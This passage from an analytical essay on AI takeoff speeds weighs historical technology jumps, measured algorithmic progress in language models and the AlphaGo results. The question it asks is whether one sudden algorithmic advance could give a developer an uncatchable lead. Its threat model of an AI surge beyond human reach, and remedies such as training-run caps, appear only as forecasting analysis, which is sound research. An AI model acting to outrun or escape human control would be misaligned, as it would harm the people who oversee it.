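| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBCO, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Most of these did not come from discovering a better method. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a giant ship would be a good idea. The ship never filled its holds. The Germans may have been able to build something like the Paris Gun years earlier, but it was inaccurate and fired small shells, so it was useful mainly for frightening Parisians. Only nuclear weapons and YBCO clearly depended on new science, although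 the bridge also relied on an unconfirmed theory about how stiff a long deck needs to be.

Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't compete with ocean liners until they could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. When they could, sixteen years of gains in speed showed up in the record all at once, and the crossing became about four times faster. Anyone who had followed the range of rockets could have predicted that the first intercontinental missile would also break the speed record. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to go extremely fast to cross an ocean.

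AI capabilities could jump in the same way if, for example, a system needed a minimum level of reliability to run a research project alone. But such a jump would not require a new algorithm, and people who measured reliability would have advance warning.

Large, clear jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.1% a year in each trend, or about a 3% chance over thirty years. But they accounted for 14% of all progress on average, so any given level of progress had about a one in seven chance of arriving in such a jump. The 14% seems more relevant to AGI, because people want to know how one particular milestone will arrive. It is probably too high for technology in general, since AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It also includes large jumps that rivals soon matched.

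Measuring jumps in years also causes a problem in fast-moving fields. Neither of the two AI trends in the investigation had a jump of more than ten years. One was the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-labelling contest, which had only two years of data before the neural network AlexNet won it in 2012. At the 4.1-fold yearly growth given earlier, training compute increases more than a millionfold in ten years. An algorithm with a compute multiplier of 1,000 would equal only about five years of that growth, so it would not count as even a moderate jump. The rarity of ten-year jumps is therefore no evidence against a thousandfold improvement in AI.

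### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the strongest case of a jump from a new principle. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives improved from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale, or two doublings. The bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 rated about 4,500, even counting the weight of its casing. That is about eleven more doublings, which would have taken some 5,500 years at the old pace. With fuller data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and at more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend.

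In *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), Grace attributes the jump in explosive power mainly to physics. Nuclear reactions release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and no reactions fall in between. A large gap in potential doesn't always produce a large jump in performance, since the first jet cars to beat piston-engined cars were only slightly faster. Grace adds that a bomb needs a critical mass of nuclear fuel to sustain a chain reaction, so weak early versions were not possible.

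Gwern, a commenter on the essay, objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. The United States later built one with the force of only ten tons of TNT, and a bomb made from poor-quality plutonium fizzles before releasing much energy. Another commenter replied that even the small American weapon was very powerful for its weight, and that the objection matters only if a weak bomb would have been easier to build in 1945. The gap in energy therefore remains the better explanation. Nobody has found a comparable gap between kinds of thinking, and the ancestors of modern humans are some evidence that intermediate levels of intelligence are possible.

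The bomb also counts against the view that people always invest gradually as a technology becomes worthwhile. A few years before 1945, most physicists did not think nuclear weapons were possible. Opinion changed from about 1939, and the United States then spent a total of about 1% of one year's national income on building them. Christiano's argument that worse versions come first does not hold for the bomb, at least for explosive power per unit of weight, because nobody could have paid for a worse version earlier.

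The advantage lasted about four years, until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949 with help from spies inside the American project. Britain followed in 1952. Grace notes that later national projects cost much less than the American one. An AI system would be easier to copy than a bomb. During its monopoly, the United States did not overpower all opposition, perhaps partly because it had few bombs at first. It had built nine by the end of its tests in the summer of 1946.

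Other records lasted much longer, probably because few people wanted to beat them. Nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years, or a building taller than the tallest pyramid for nearly four thousand. The bomb is a better guide to a powerful AI method because rivals would try hard to copy such a method.

### How algorithms improve

Algorithms might improve differently from physical objects such as bombs and bridges. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced 113 families of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family includes all the methods that give exact solutions to the same problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new method as an improvement if, in the worst case, the number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem than in earlier methods.

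Just under half of the families had barely improved since their first algorithm, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. Most of that 14% were problems like the first lamp puzzle, where somebody found a way to avoid a search that took exponentially many steps.

The answer for the families in between depends heavily on the size of the problem.

| Items in the problem | Typical (median) yearly improvement | Families that improved faster than hardware |
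|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Many improvements in ordinary algorithms are scale-dependent, meaning that they save more on larger problems. For example, suppose that finding the item most similar to a given one in a set of *n* items takes *n* steps. An algorithm that takes only log₂ *n* steps reduces the number of steps by a factor of *n*/log₂ *n*, which is about 15 for a hundred items and about 4 million for a hundred million items.

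Sherry and Thompson describe algorithmic gains as "large, but infrequent", whereas hardware improved smoothly. The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. In 1971 the computer scientist Donald Knuth found a way to arrange a search tree in about *n*³ steps, where the obvious method took exponentially many. Later that year, Hu and Tucker reduced this to about *n* log *n*. For a thousand items, that is roughly 10,000 steps instead of a billion.

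This supports step 2, but the largest gains are so large partly because they are measured from the first algorithm in a family, which is often brute force. Nobody would have used brute force on a million items. People made do with rough answers or smaller problems, so the new method helped them less than the ratio suggests. An improvement on paper can also be useless in practice. A 1990 method for multiplying tables of numbers has so much fixed overhead that, to Sherry and Thompson's knowledge, no one has ever implemented it. They found that this was unusual, at least among the 65% of families for which they could count the actual steps.

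Discoveries have also slowed down. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families then known, and the share fell in later decades. One explanation is that about half of such problems already have algorithms whose number of steps grows as slowly as is mathematically possible, according to an analysis cited by Li, Lynch and colleagues in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026). No intelligence could improve the growth rate of those algorithms further. Memory use has changed even less. According to *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025), nearly 80% of families had made no progress on it since their first algorithm, by the same kind of measure.

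### Approximate answers

People rarely need exact answers, and an AI would rarely need them either. Li and colleagues therefore examined how much faster algorithms can be when they are allowed some error. Their example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of stops. Finding the exact solution for one case with 85,900 stops took the equivalent of 136 years on a single processor. An approximate method can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes, and it guarantees a route at most one and a half times as long as the shortest.

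Only about 20% of the 118 problems in the survey have benefited significantly from approximation. Nearly all the gains that depend on problem size were either negligible or enormous. Li and colleagues therefore doubt that deep learning, which always approximates, will find good approximations for most problems.

This warning applies mainly to guarantees. An approximate algorithm's guarantee must hold in every possible case, while a scientist or a neural network can be very useful by doing well in the cases that come up. The survey does suggest that nobody should expect one new method to speed up everything, though it might help enormously where it works.

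### One routine or a whole system?

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), an earlier study, found much smoother progress in areas that included chess, Go, physics simulation and machine learning. Better algorithms had contributed roughly 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware. The algorithmic improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve from year to year.

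*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) explains how Grace separated hardware gains from software gains in chess and Go. She estimated how much a program's rating rises when hardware speed doubles, and credited the rest of the improvement to software. She considered her figures optimistic because fast-moving areas attract attention and are easier to measure. The figures are also old. AI Impacts noted by 2017 that progress in machine learning had sped up since the study, so even a smooth record of algorithmic progress can soon be out of date.

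The two studies measured different things. Sherry and Thompson followed individual algorithms, while Grace mostly followed the performance of whole systems, which combine many algorithms. Suppose one routine takes up a share *p* of a program's running time, and somebody makes it *s* times faster. The whole program then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

If a routine takes 10% of a program's running time, even an infinitely fast replacement makes the program only about 11% faster, but if it takes 99.9%, the same replacement makes the program a thousand times faster. Large jumps in individual algorithms can therefore add up to smooth progress in a system with many parts, which is how Hanson would expect intelligence to improve. If intelligence instead depends almost entirely on a simple core, the record of sudden jumps in single algorithms is the better guide. We can't tell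 from history which pattern applies unless we know whether intelligence has such a core.

### The choice of measure

Anyone looking for a jump can find a measure that shows one, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, which AI Impacts mentions as the kind of statistic it avoided. Serious measures can also give different results. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, and the 2,085-year jump exists only for short messages. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the even steeper curve that ship sizes had actually been following.

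Nuclear weapons brought almost no jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 including development. TNT itself cost about $10,500 per ton. The data are poor, and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015), Grace replies that progress is probably smoother on measures people care about, because they search hard for improvements and usually find many small ones. The later investigation somewhat supports this. The 16 trends about single features of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The six trends that came closer to a product's whole purpose had only two jumps in total, neither large.

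Six trends are a small sample, though, and Grace points out a possible exception. Delivering a nuclear bomb took one aircraft, while delivering the same explosive force in ordinary bombs took a great many aircraft and crews, so the full cost of an attack may well have fallen suddenly. The effect on a country's chance of winning the war would be an even better measure, but nobody has data for it. The claim about AI is similarly hard to test, because it concerns whether people could catch up, and a smooth trend in the price of an AI system's answers would be weak evidence either way.

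Another objection is that AI Impacts left out measures that start at zero. It required at least two earlier values to calculate a trend, because otherwise every invention would count as an infinite jump in the number of copies of itself. If AGI brought an entirely new ability, this method would miss it. AI Impacts replies that an important new ability would also show up in some broader measure, which works well for several of the ten cases. For example, people had sent messages across the Atlantic by ship for centuries before the first transatlantic telegram in 1858, and the jump appears clearly in that longer record. AI Impacts admits that it has not specifically checked whether technologies of great eventual value tend to start high.

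### Is general intelligence like anything else?

The most basic objection is that general intelligence has no reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases from which a forecaster can estimate the odds. An AI might design its successor, which a bridge cannot do. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the view that general intelligence may have a critical threshold, so that a machine "becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". If so, averages taken from ships, cotton gins and sorting routines are not evidence about AI.

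AI Impacts treats the historical rate of sudden jumps as a starting point and asks for specific reasons to depart from it. This seems right, because every important technology is new in some way, so novelty alone is a poor guide to whether one will cause a jump. Nuclear weapons differed from all earlier explosives and the telegraph from all earlier mail, and the historical record already includes both. Penicillin was also new, yet AI Impacts found no sudden drop in American syphilis cases or deaths, since an effective treatment already existed and deaths had begun to fall before penicillin could have been widely used.

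But the bomb also shows when a forecaster should abandon the historical rate of improvement. By 1940 explosives had improved slowly for centuries, but a physicist who knew how much energy a splitting uranium atom releases had good reason to ignore that record, because the energy had been measured. People who expect a sudden leap in AI have the example of the human brain, but no measurement of how much better than the brain another method could be.

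Given the historical record, a large jump is therefore unlikely by default, but good evidence about a particular algorithm could outweigh that record. There is less historical support for the claim that such a jump would put AI beyond human reach. The advances that rivals most wanted to copy gave their discoverers a lead of a few years at most, although all of those rivals were human.

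## Experiments on the gains from new learning algorithms

Machine learning allows a more direct test than ships and telegraphs do. Researchers can rebuild a method from ten years ago, train it and a modern one on the same data, and measure how much compute the newer method saves. They can test only methods that have already been discovered, but they can learn how large a single improvement has been and whether anyone could have recognized its size at the time.

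### A halving every eight months

The best-known estimate for language models came from published results, not from such an experiment. For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and his colleagues collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula for a model's error in predicting text,

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is a floor that no model can get below. They then let *N* and *D* grow by a fixed percentage each year, as if newer models were larger and had read more than they really had. On the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months.

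Gundlach and colleagues put the resulting gain at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. That is 14.4 halvings of the compute required, which would take a little under ten years at one halving every eight months. The gain is very uncertain, because Ho's team gave a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months for the halving time. Over those same ten years or so, a halving every 14 months gives a gain of about 300-fold, and a halving every 5 months gives a gain of more than 8 million-fold.

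The formula behind the estimate assumes that algorithms improve steadily, though forecasters usually read the estimate as showing a steady stream of new ideas. Ho's team also tried versions in which the exponents α and β could change over time, and these predicted the results almost as well. The data therefore fit both a stream of small improvements and a few changes in how well models use extra compute. A later estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also assumes that improvements help equally at every compute budget and leaves the alternative to future work.

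### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. In a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one modern part at a time with an older one to measure each part's compute multiplier.

| Modern part | Older part | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's work | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
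| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler way of rescaling | The standard way | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the size of adjustments | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

These gains are small, and they overlap. When the researchers put four older parts back at once, the actual factor was 1.33, compared with the 3.55 expected from multiplying the separate gains. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping parts one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

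As noted earlier, the complete modern transformer has a 7.9-fold advantage over the LSTM at this scale, less than the 21.7-fold advantage predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The researchers then multiplied the 7.9 by published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: about 2 for a design called mixture of experts, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into pieces. The result is about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

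These results fit poorly with Hanson's view of intelligence as an accumulation of small insights. At small scale, the insights in the table helped little, and they helped less together than separately. The researchers did not experiment with better data, so small improvements could still accumulate there.

### Two curves with different slopes

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing factor by training both designs at many sizes. All the models learned from the same web text, and they were so small that the final experiments took three days on eight chips. With the floor at 1.9, the error above the floor followed these curves:

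LSTM: 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

Transformer: 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

If a transformer trains with compute *T*, these curves mean that an LSTM needs *m* times as much to match it, where

*m* = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.067) × *T*^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 0.0000094 × *T*^0.388.

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by 10^0.388, or about 2.4.

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Times as much compute an equally good LSTM needs |
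|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1 |
| 10^15 | 6 |
| 10^17 | 37 |
| 10^19 | 220 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3,600 |

The last three rows are extrapolations beyond the largest LSTMs in the experiment. An earlier version of the paper had slightly different fits. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research group Forethought, quotes that version's figures as about 6 at 10^15 FLOP, 28 at 10^17, and an extrapolated 91 at the compute of the first transformers in 2017.

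Refinements made after 2017 hardly changed the slope. A transformer with older parts had an exponent of 0.089, so replacing the LSTM raised the exponent by 0.022, and the later refinements raised it by only 0.004.

The only other strongly scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided compute between larger models and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who built a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. The correction's multiplier, according to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, is only about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and more than 40 at 10^25. So a scale-dependent gain can come from dividing compute better, without a new way of learning.

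### Two changes and most of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the budget for 2023. At that scale, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers, a 3.7-fold gain to the Chinchilla correction and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else they count, for a total of about 3,360. Because such gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. Measured this way, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the progress. Adding the Chinchilla correction, the other change that depends on scale, brings the share to 88%. The total is 6.5 times too small to explain the full 22,000-fold gain.

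The estimate of the total gain has also varied between versions of the paper, much more than the share attributed to the two changes. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gives 6,930 for the same period, while a later revision gives 3,360. An earlier version extended the estimate to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the budget it used for 2025. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary from the researchers' laboratory, attributes 91% of the gain at that budget to the two changes.

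Forethought quotes the earlier version's projection that efficiency rose 21,400-fold while compute was growing. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the same inventions would have produced a 155-fold gain. The remaining factor of 138 came from using them with larger compute budgets. Measured in doublings, the gain falls by about half, from 14.4 to 7.3.

Forethought spreads these gains over 2017 to 2025 and gets doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. That period seems too short. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calculates a 2.23-fold yearly gain from the same version, which implies a period of about twelve years and therefore longer doubling times.

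Even the fixed-compute figure measures only how much these particular inventions would have helped. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that work well at large scale because they were scaling up. If their compute had stayed limited, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

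The results also show that a single invention followed by years of increases in training compute can look like continuous invention. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that all use the same method, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against a plainer transformer. Ho's smooth trend is therefore poor evidence that algorithms improve without large steps.

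### Doubts about the extrapolation

Ho finds the argument plausible, but he points out that its conclusions extend to 10^23 FLOP, while the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 and the other experiments at about 10^18. The slopes might not stay constant over five more orders of magnitude.

Small changes in slope make a large difference over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. When they held the measured error at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in all these cases, so the experiment is better evidence of which changes mattered than of how large their effects were.

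The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Engineers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs. They say better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slopes. They tried LSTMs with two layers, but these performed worse than those with one.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM predicts text better than a standard transformer trained with the same compute. The transformer still outperforms the older LSTM, but this result weakens the case that only the transformer could have provided that improvement. People without the transformer would have had at least one other way to catch up, although it took years to find.

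Ho's other main doubt is how much of the gain comes from data rather than algorithms. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, the nearly six years between the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would bring a millionfold improvement, and he does not think their algorithms differ enough to explain a gain that large. He suspects that much of the difference comes from better training text, including text generated by other models. For example, a small model called DistilBERT was trained to imitate a larger one and kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But this method requires a stronger model to imitate, so on its own it helps developers who are catching up more than those with the most capable models.

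*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) measures progress by test scores instead of prediction error. The training compute of the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the estimated gains from techniques that companies share or keep secret. Those techniques mattered much more for small models that reach a modest score with little compute. This appears to conflict with Gundlach and colleagues, who found little algorithmic progress at small scale. Using large models to teach small ones could explain part of the difference, because it can raise test scores without improving the learning method.

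### The dispute over mixture of experts

A mixture of experts is a network divided into many parts, only a few of which process any given word, so the model can be very large without using much compute per word. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed published comparisons and counted the design as an improvement of at most about a factor of 2, regardless of scale.

Forethought thinks this figure is too low and that the advantage grows with compute. It cites one paper that estimates a multiplier of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20 at 10^20. The two estimates do not fit together well, since a growing multiplier should be larger at the larger budget, but both papers found that the multiplier grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues now accept that newer recipes for choosing the number of experts may be scale-dependent. They left these recipes out because their study ends in 2023.

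If Forethought is right, scale-dependent changes account for even more of the progress than the experiments suggest. But the additional progress would come from a different kind of change from the transformer, because engineers made it by refining an existing design. That would support Christiano's view that worse versions come first.

### What happens if a discovery comes late?

A scale-dependent method brings a larger jump the later it is found. With training compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the formula for *m* implies that a modern transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by a factor of 4.1^0.388, or about 1.7, for every year of delay. If the transformer were introduced at 10^17 FLOP, its multiplier of 37 would equal about two and a half years of growth in compute, rising to 3,600, or almost six years of growth, if it were introduced at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

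This is the best experimental support for a sudden step. A six-year step falls short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, although six years is a long time in AI. The calculation also assumes that developers would have kept spending more on LSTMs as the returns fell. They might have spent less, or looked harder for a replacement.

Forethought argues that such a method also becomes easier to notice. If nobody had discovered the transformer, in 2026 even a very badly built one might be 100 times better than an LSTM, while a good one would be 1,000 times better. Researchers would need less skill to recognise the improvement, so a method with a very large advantage at today's budgets is unlikely to go unnoticed once people test it.

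However, someone has to test a new algorithm at a large enough scale to see its advantage. The two fitted curves cross near 10^13 FLOP, so a researcher testing at that scale would see no reason to prefer the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might perform worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large ones. A company that tests ideas only in small experiments would reject these methods. It could also adopt methods that stop helping at larger scales. Forethought cites a paper which found that removing poor text from the training data helps at small scale, but that with enough compute it is better not to filter.

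A small group that discovered a method whose benefits depend on scale might also gain little from it. The largest gains would go to whoever had the most chips, and their training runs would be easier for others to observe and control. Byrnes, by contrast, forecasts a new method that needs only one gaming graphics card.

Forethought draws a related conclusion about restraint, one of the remedies that step 5 has to rule out. Some proposals would cap the size of training runs. If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, a cap would hold back progress for longer than people used to think, and banning research on algorithms would be less necessary. But a plan that let training runs grow to 10^32 FLOP while trying to slow algorithmic research would probably fail, because larger experiments would keep making new methods easier to find.

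Forethought is cautious about forecasting from the past record. Growing compute might make very different methods practical, with much larger or smaller gains than earlier ones. The two or three known examples are too few to tell which.

### Does a short list of improvements mean a sudden takeoff?

Byrnes drew a bolder conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026. He thinks the transformer made a huge difference, but that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have added perhaps another factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He says he has no experience training language models and wrote the post quickly.

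He attributes the rest of the apparent progress partly to better data and partly to efficient use of particular chips, which has a ceiling because a chip cannot be more than 100% busy. He also suspects double counting in Amodei's estimate that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60% busy, buys more, and finds that connecting them lowers this to 40%. If its engineers then get back to 60%, someone might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also count all the new chips as extra compute.

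Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small program that matched GPT-2's score on a set of tests with $73 of training. Training GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 seven years earlier, roughly 600 times as much. He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to better use of the hardware and 8 to better data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit his account, so they show only that his account is possible.

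Byrnes argues that developers get close to the best performance of a new method fairly soon. If they do, there would be little delay between the first working version of brain-like AI and a very efficient one. His opponents expect many improvements that would together take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports his view, though he calls it weak evidence.

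The evidence seems even weaker than he suggests. A factor of 10 is small compared with the transformer's advantage at large scale, but it could delay a developer who was short of chips. He also estimates that a hastily written first program might be 20 times less efficient than it could be on the same hardware. He leaves data out of the comparison because he expects brain-like AI not to rely on training data. If he is wrong, developers would still have to do much of the slow work he sets aside.

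### Lower error and greater ability

Gundlach and colleagues' multipliers are all based on the error in predicting text, which falls very slowly as compute grows. On the transformer's curve, a model trained with a thousand times as much compute still has 1,000^(−0.093), or 53%, of the error above the floor. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the fitted curves give a total error of about 2.66 for the transformer and 3.21 for the LSTM. An error of *L* is equivalent, on average, to choosing among *e*^*L* equally likely options, so a compute multiplier of 3,600 reduces the choice from about 25 options to 14.

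This model is a better predictor, but nobody can tell from those numbers what it could do that the other model could not. The smooth curves also apply narrowly. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), the clear relationship is between the size of a model, the amount of text from a fixed source, and the error on that same source.

A system's success rate on a long task can change much faster than its error rate on each step. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. But raising per-step reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% only increases success from 95% to 99.5%. Both improvements cut mistakes tenfold, so the same proportional cut can make a system far more useful or barely affect it, depending on how reliable it already was.

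Researchers have debated such effects, which they call "emergent" abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks, including arithmetic, on which smaller language models did little better than chance and larger ones did well. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted them. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. If a sum earns credit only when every digit is right, a model can improve for a long time without scoring any points. With partial credit, many of the sudden gains became gradual.

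In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tests, models stayed near chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even with more gradual scoring. Scoring therefore explains some of the sudden changes, but perhaps not all. Partial credit can give developers earlier warning of these changes, but an all-or-nothing task still matters just as much to the person who needs it done.

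These researchers mostly compared larger and smaller models, so abilities can appear suddenly without a new algorithm. A new algorithm could make the effect stronger. If one suddenly gave the same gain as almost six years of growth in compute, a model could cross several thresholds at once instead of one after another. This would depend on where the thresholds were, which can't be determined from prediction error alone.

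Developers can also make a model more capable without making it better at predicting its original training text. Forethought thinks the largest single improvement of recent years probably came from rewarding models for step-by-step reasoning that reaches correct answers. This training works poorly on small models, because a model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reward. Its benefit probably depends on scale too, but nobody has measured how its compute multiplier changes with scale.

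## What happened when AI systems overtook people

Board games are the best-documented cases of machines passing people, because every game has a result and serious players have ratings. A learning method also took a board game program from random moves to far above every human player within days, which is the closest thing so far to what steps 3 and 4 describe.

### Learning from self-play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. The AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without the human games that AlphaGo had first trained on.

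AlphaGo Zero's neural network looks at the board and produces a probability *p* for each possible move, along with an estimate *v* of the result. A search then explores 1,600 continuations in about 0.4 seconds, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has seldom tried. The search gives each move a new probability, π, which is usually a better guide than *p*. The program plays both sides of millions of games in this way, while training adjusts the network to reduce

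(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*.

Here *z* is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the sum covers all possible moves. The full formula also has a term that discourages very large numbers in the network. The first part shrinks as the network predicts results better, and the second shrinks as its first guesses get closer to the search's results. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

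After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips while the older version used 48.

Silver and colleagues also trained the same network design on games by human experts. This version played better at first and remained better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. This supports Byrnes's suspicion that imitation gets in the way, at least in a game that a program can practice without limit.

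The Elo system, which chess and Go players use for ratings, converts a difference of *d* points into an expected share of games won:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has ever had a rating above 3,900. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for a player rated 3,900.

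| Program | Date | Elo rating | Expected wins against a human rated 3,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1% |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 28% |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 99.6% |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days' training | October 2017 | 5,185 | 99.94% |

The percentages are rough, because the ratings come mostly from games the programs played against each other, with five seconds a move. If they were exact, the best human would beat AlphaGo Zero about once in 1,600 games.

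Part of this lead comes from speed. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan. The other 2,100 points came from search, which examines possible sequences of moves far faster than a person can.

### One method for three games

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a slightly more general version of the method. The researchers used it for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Starting from random play each time, AlphaZero passed the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, the leading shogi program after less than two, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee after eight.

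In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million, but AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest. Its better judgement of where to look made up for Stockfish being almost 900 times faster. This is a real example of what the lamp puzzles in section 2 illustrated, although Stockfish also searches selectively rather than by brute force.

The training times make the progress sound more sudden than it was. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate the practice games, so four hours of training took 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip. Few organisations could have done this in four hours in 2017.

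AlphaZero was also less general than its success at three games suggests. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that mastered Go could not play chess. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had already written in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that progress so far had been towards general ways of building narrow systems, and that this need not bring general systems much closer.

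### Did Go and chess break their trends?

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that Yudkowsky likes to cite AlphaGo as a jump, while Christiano likes to cite chess programs, which improved gradually. Both examples are more complicated than that.

Go programs took more than thirty years to cross the range of human ability. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) dates the first program to 1968. Programs had passed human beginners by 1987 and reached the level of the best professionals only in 2017. Some were useful before then. By 2011 a program called Zen could beat most hobbyists, and some strong players practised against it.

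Brundage thought that much of AlphaGo's apparent leap came from money and effort. Between 15 and 20 people worked on it, many more than on any earlier Go program he knew of. The largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. The smallest ran on 48 processors and one graphics chip, and was only slightly better than the leading rivals. Adding hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200, an amateur's level, to well over 3,000, a professional's level.

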